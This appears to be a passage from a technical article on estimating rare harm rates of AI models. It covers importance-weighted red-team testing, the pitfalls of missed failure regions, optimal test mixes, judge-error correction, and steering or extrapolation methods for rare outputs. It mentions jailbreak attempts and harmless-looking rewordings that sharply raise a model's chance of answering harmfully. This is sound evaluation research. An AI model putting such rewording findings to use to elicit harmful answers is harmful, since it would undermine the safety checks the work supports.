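Engineers who simulate rare failures know this problem well. They often draw test conditions from a distribution that makes failure common, then weight the results to correct for the change. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, whose main application is self-driving cars, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that hitting more failures doesn't by itself improve the estimate, and that the method can badly underestimate the risk while standard checks show nothing wrong. The red team finds about 425 harms in 10,000 tests, where random target inputs would give 4.4, but its estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 30 per 100,000 compared with 21 for the random inputs.

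*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) analyses what happens when a system can fail in two separate ways and the tester has planned for only one. For example, suppose a disturbance follows the standard normal distribution, and the system fails if it is above 3 or below −3.2. The true failure rate is 204 per 100,000, and the lower region accounts for 69 of these. A tester who knows only about the upper region draws disturbances from a normal distribution centred on 3. Half the draws then cause a failure, and the weighted estimate soon settles near 135 per 100,000 with a small standard error. Only about one draw in 3.5 billion falls below −3.2, and it would have a weight of more than a million. The estimator is unbiased only because such draws are possible, but a test is very unlikely to include one.

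The example is more extreme than the red team's case, where the missing harm turns up in one set out of ten, but it shows why an unbiased estimator gives little assurance about a single set of tests. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) concludes that it is hard to tell in practice whether a sample is large enough to have found every region that matters, and leaves better diagnostics to future work.

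#### A more honest limit

The evaluator can do better by treating the missing harm as a count of zero. Suppose a type of input makes up a share s of the target, and the source contains n tests of that type with no harm. By the rule of three, the type's risk is at most about 3/n, so it adds at most 3s/n to the harm rate. Since its weight w is s divided by n/n_S, the limit can also be written as

3s/n = 3w/n_S

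For ordinary inputs this is 3 × 9.5/10,000, or 285 per 100,000. An evaluator who sees no harm from them should report something like 34.5 from the other inputs, plus anything from 0 to 285 from ordinary ones. The tests don't support the much narrower range of "25 to 44". An evaluator can check any source quickly with the same formula, by multiplying the largest weight by three and dividing by the number of tests. If the answer is well above the harm rate that the evaluator cares about, finding no harm in the heavily weighted tests is only weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

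If the roughly 1,900 ordinary inputs from the labelled target tests are also clean, adding them would lower the limit to 98. Lowering it to 4.4, a tenth of the true rate, would take about 65,000 clean ordinary tests.

Inputs that the source doesn't cover are worse, because they could raise the harm rate by as much as their share of the traffic. To keep that possible increase below a tenth of the harm rate, their share would have to be below 4.4 per 100,000, or about one input in 23,000. The evaluator's 50,000 unlabelled target inputs are too few to confirm this. Even if all of them had a close match in the source, the upper limit from the rule of three would be an uncovered share of 6 per 100,000. A worst-case bound is therefore useful for common harms, but for rare ones the evaluator nearly always has to assume something about the risk of uncovered inputs or test some of them.

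### Weights known by design

Some of these difficulties disappear when the evaluator chooses the sampling probabilities. Pinterest does this to measure the share of views that go to content violating its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for more than a year. A safety model first gives every item a risk score. The system then draws items with probability proportional to

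number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by the probability of drawing it. The small constant gives every viewed item some chance of selection, even if the safety model rates it harmless. Using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone.

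The risk score can be wrong without biasing the estimate, because the probability of drawing each item is known. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores progressively worse at separating violating items from the rest, and the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Moderate deterioration widened the confidence intervals by 27% and severe deterioration by 63%, as the share of violating items in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. Effective sample size hardly changed, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations found.

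When the weights are estimated, the same kind of mistake causes bias. A keyword rule that misclassified one in ten jailbreak attempts as borderline requests raised the chat assistant's estimated harm rate from 44 to 78 per 100,000. If the operator had used that rule to choose which of its own inputs to test, it would have sampled the misclassified attempts with the same probability as borderline requests and weighted them accordingly, so the estimate would still have averaged 44.

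Designed sampling requires the target's own inputs and permission to run the model on them, which outside evaluators rarely have. It also doesn't make harm more frequent. If the design draws only 1,000 ordinary inputs, those inputs will again produce no harm in 90% of samples. Pinterest budgets for many more labels, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy area. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for tail risks in OpenAI's simulations, in which evaluators sample more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the oversampling.

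Neither kind of weight corrects the judge's mistakes, which matter more as harms become rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items makes about half of all recorded violations false. The same judge would wrongly flag about one of the red team's 1,000 ordinary responses, and that one mistake would add 95 per 100,000 to the estimate. If f is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags and r the share of harmful ones it catches, a standard correction is

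true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

For the chat assistant, the evaluator would have to know f to within a few cases per 100,000, which takes a very large set of human-checked labels. A simpler option is to have experts reread every flagged response that has a large weight, as Pinterest does when a measured rate jumps unexpectedly. Rereading removes false alarms but doesn't find harms the judge missed.

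### The best mix of tests

An evaluator who can choose the inputs also has to decide how many of each type to test. Let q(x) be the share of tests spent on input x. For a rare harm, the variance of the plain average with n tests is approximately

(1/n) × Σ P_T(x)² μ(x)/q(x)

Write a(x) for P_T(x)√μ(x), so that the sum becomes Σ a(x)²/q(x). Because the shares q(x) add up to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that this sum can't be smaller than (Σ a(x))², and it reaches that minimum when q(x) is proportional to a(x). The best mix is therefore

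q(x) ∝ P_T(x) √P(Y = 1 | x)

Chen and Choe prove a more general version for any outcome, including a yes/no harm label. For the chat assistant, a(x) is 0.0095 for ordinary inputs, 0.00346 for borderline requests and 0.00032 for jailbreak attempts. Dividing each by their total gives a mix of 72%, 26% and 2%.

| Mix of 10,000 tests | Ordinary | Borderline | Jailbreak | Standard error per 100,000 | Equivalent number of random target tests |
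|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30 | 4,750 |
| Same as the target | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 21 | 10,000 |
| In proportion to harm caused | 21.6% | 55.7% | 22.7% | 21 | 10,000 |
| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 18 | 14,300 |
| Best mix | 72% | 26% | 2% | 13 | 24,900 |

The best mix is about 2.5 times as efficient as testing random target inputs. It looks much more like ordinary traffic than like a red-team set, even though ordinary inputs cause less than a quarter of the harm. Sampling each type in proportion to the harm it causes is no better than sampling at random, whatever the risks are, because the larger weights on common low-risk inputs cancel the gain from knowing where harm lies. The square-root rule is a compromise between the two. Splitting tests equally among the three types requires no knowledge of the risks and does better than either random or harm-proportional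 sampling.

Sampling risky inputs too heavily can widen the confidence interval. Dobi and colleagues simulated sampling with the risk score raised to different powers. Using the plain score made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score, and squaring it narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

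A gain of 2.5 times is also modest, since the evaluator would still need about 91,000 tests, instead of 227,000, for a standard error of a tenth of the rate. The gain is limited because the evaluator treats all ordinary inputs alike. Suppose that all the harm from ordinary inputs came from one in a hundred of them, each with a 1% risk, and that the evaluator could recognise these inputs beforehand. The best mix would then be about 20 times as efficient as random sampling. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from finding out which apparently ordinary inputs are risky, which a red team trying to break the model may never investigate.

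The formula also needs the risks, which the evaluator doesn't know. Chen and Choe recommend a pilot: test some inputs, estimate the risks, and choose the remaining inputs accordingly. In one version of their theory, the best pilot size grows as n^(2/3), where n is the total number of tests. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 460 out of 10,000 tests, and 460 random target inputs have an 82% chance of producing no harm. Without a floor like Pinterest's, an evaluator who took such a result literally would set the risk of ordinary inputs to zero and never test them again.

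Pooling existing sources is an easier way to get a reasonable mix. Combining the 10,000 red-team tests with 10,000 tests on the filtered public chats described above gives a pool that is 52.5% ordinary, 27.5% borderline and 20% jailbreak attempts. Each source supplies inputs that are scarce in the other. With exact weights, the standard error falls from 30 to about 10 per 100,000, the same as for 40,700 random target tests. The calculation still assumes that an ordinary public chat carries the same risk as an ordinary input to the assistant.

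### Estimating rare outputs

Another line of research keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's random choice of words leads to harm. Researchers then know the weights exactly, because a language model calculates the probability of every word it writes. This work grew out of attempts to forecast rare failures across many inputs. In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied the chance that an input drawn from a given distribution makes a model produce a particular output. Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to forecast the worst risk among a large number of future queries. Angell and colleagues point out that repeated sampling took too much computation for Jones's team, so the team used the probability of one handwritten harmful answer as a stand-in for the risk of each query.

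Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a query more directly. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a direction associated with harmful answers to its internal activity. For each query, they sample answers from the unsafe version, label them, and weight each harmful one by

probability under the original model/probability under the unsafe version

A search procedure determined how strongly to alter the model, since a version that is too different produces answers the original would almost never write. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000.

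*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates rare failure rates from about 1,000 labelled responses. The method compares a model before and after safety training, reverses the change in its word probabilities, and goes further in that direction until failures are common. It measures the failure rate and how quickly that rate changes along this path, then extrapolates back to the safety-trained model. The estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements for 37 of 41 failure rates, some below 10 per 100,000. The tests used one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code, such as a password check that leaks information through its timing.

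Besides extrapolating, Reichherzer and colleagues reweighted the same failures with exact probability ratios, which shows what happens when a source misses part of the harm. Reweighting worked well when the altered model failed in the same ways as the safe one. In one task, the altered model produced none of the programs that made up the safe model's failures, and the reweighted rate was 1.3% of the true one (95% interval 0.8% to 2.0%). In another task with almost no coverage, one rare failure with a huge weight made the estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation was within about 30% of the true rate in both tasks, but it did worse than reweighting where coverage was nearly complete.

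Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of an altered one. Their method pauses the model partway through writing many responses, copies the partial responses that seem likely to end in harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. In its best settings, it was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. It also handles changes in the definition of harm better. When they widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, reusing samples from methods built for the old definition underestimated the new rate by around 60%, while most versions of their own method were within about 2%. Red-team prompts written for one policy may similarly cover few of the harms in the next.

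These three methods measure μ(x) for a chosen input, but they don't determine which inputs to choose or how common each one is in the deployment, P_T(x). Measuring the risk of each of the red team's 1,000 ordinary prompts with 500 samples would take 500,000 responses, more than twice the 227,000 random target tests that give a standard error of a tenth of the rate. Measuring only 50 of them would take 25,000 responses and would work well if every ordinary prompt carried the same 0.01% risk. But if all the harm came from one ordinary prompt in a hundred, the 50 would include no risky prompts about 60% of the time.

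Risk can vary sharply even among prompts that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the riskiest rewording. Typical differences are smaller, since this was the riskiest of 25. An embedding would probably place the two versions close together, and a domain classifier would give them similar weights.

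Angell and colleagues also used their risk estimates to forecast the highest risk among unseen queries, with good results. But their "deployment" set was a random 70% of the same collection of rewordings, so the mix of prompts didn't change. They chose prompts with a fair chance of causing misbehaviour, because the risk from a typical safe prompt is too low for ordinary sampling to provide a check on the method. As a next step, they propose modelling how users write safe prompts and estimating how often those prompts lead to harm. The evaluator would then need to know how closely the simulated users resemble the real ones.
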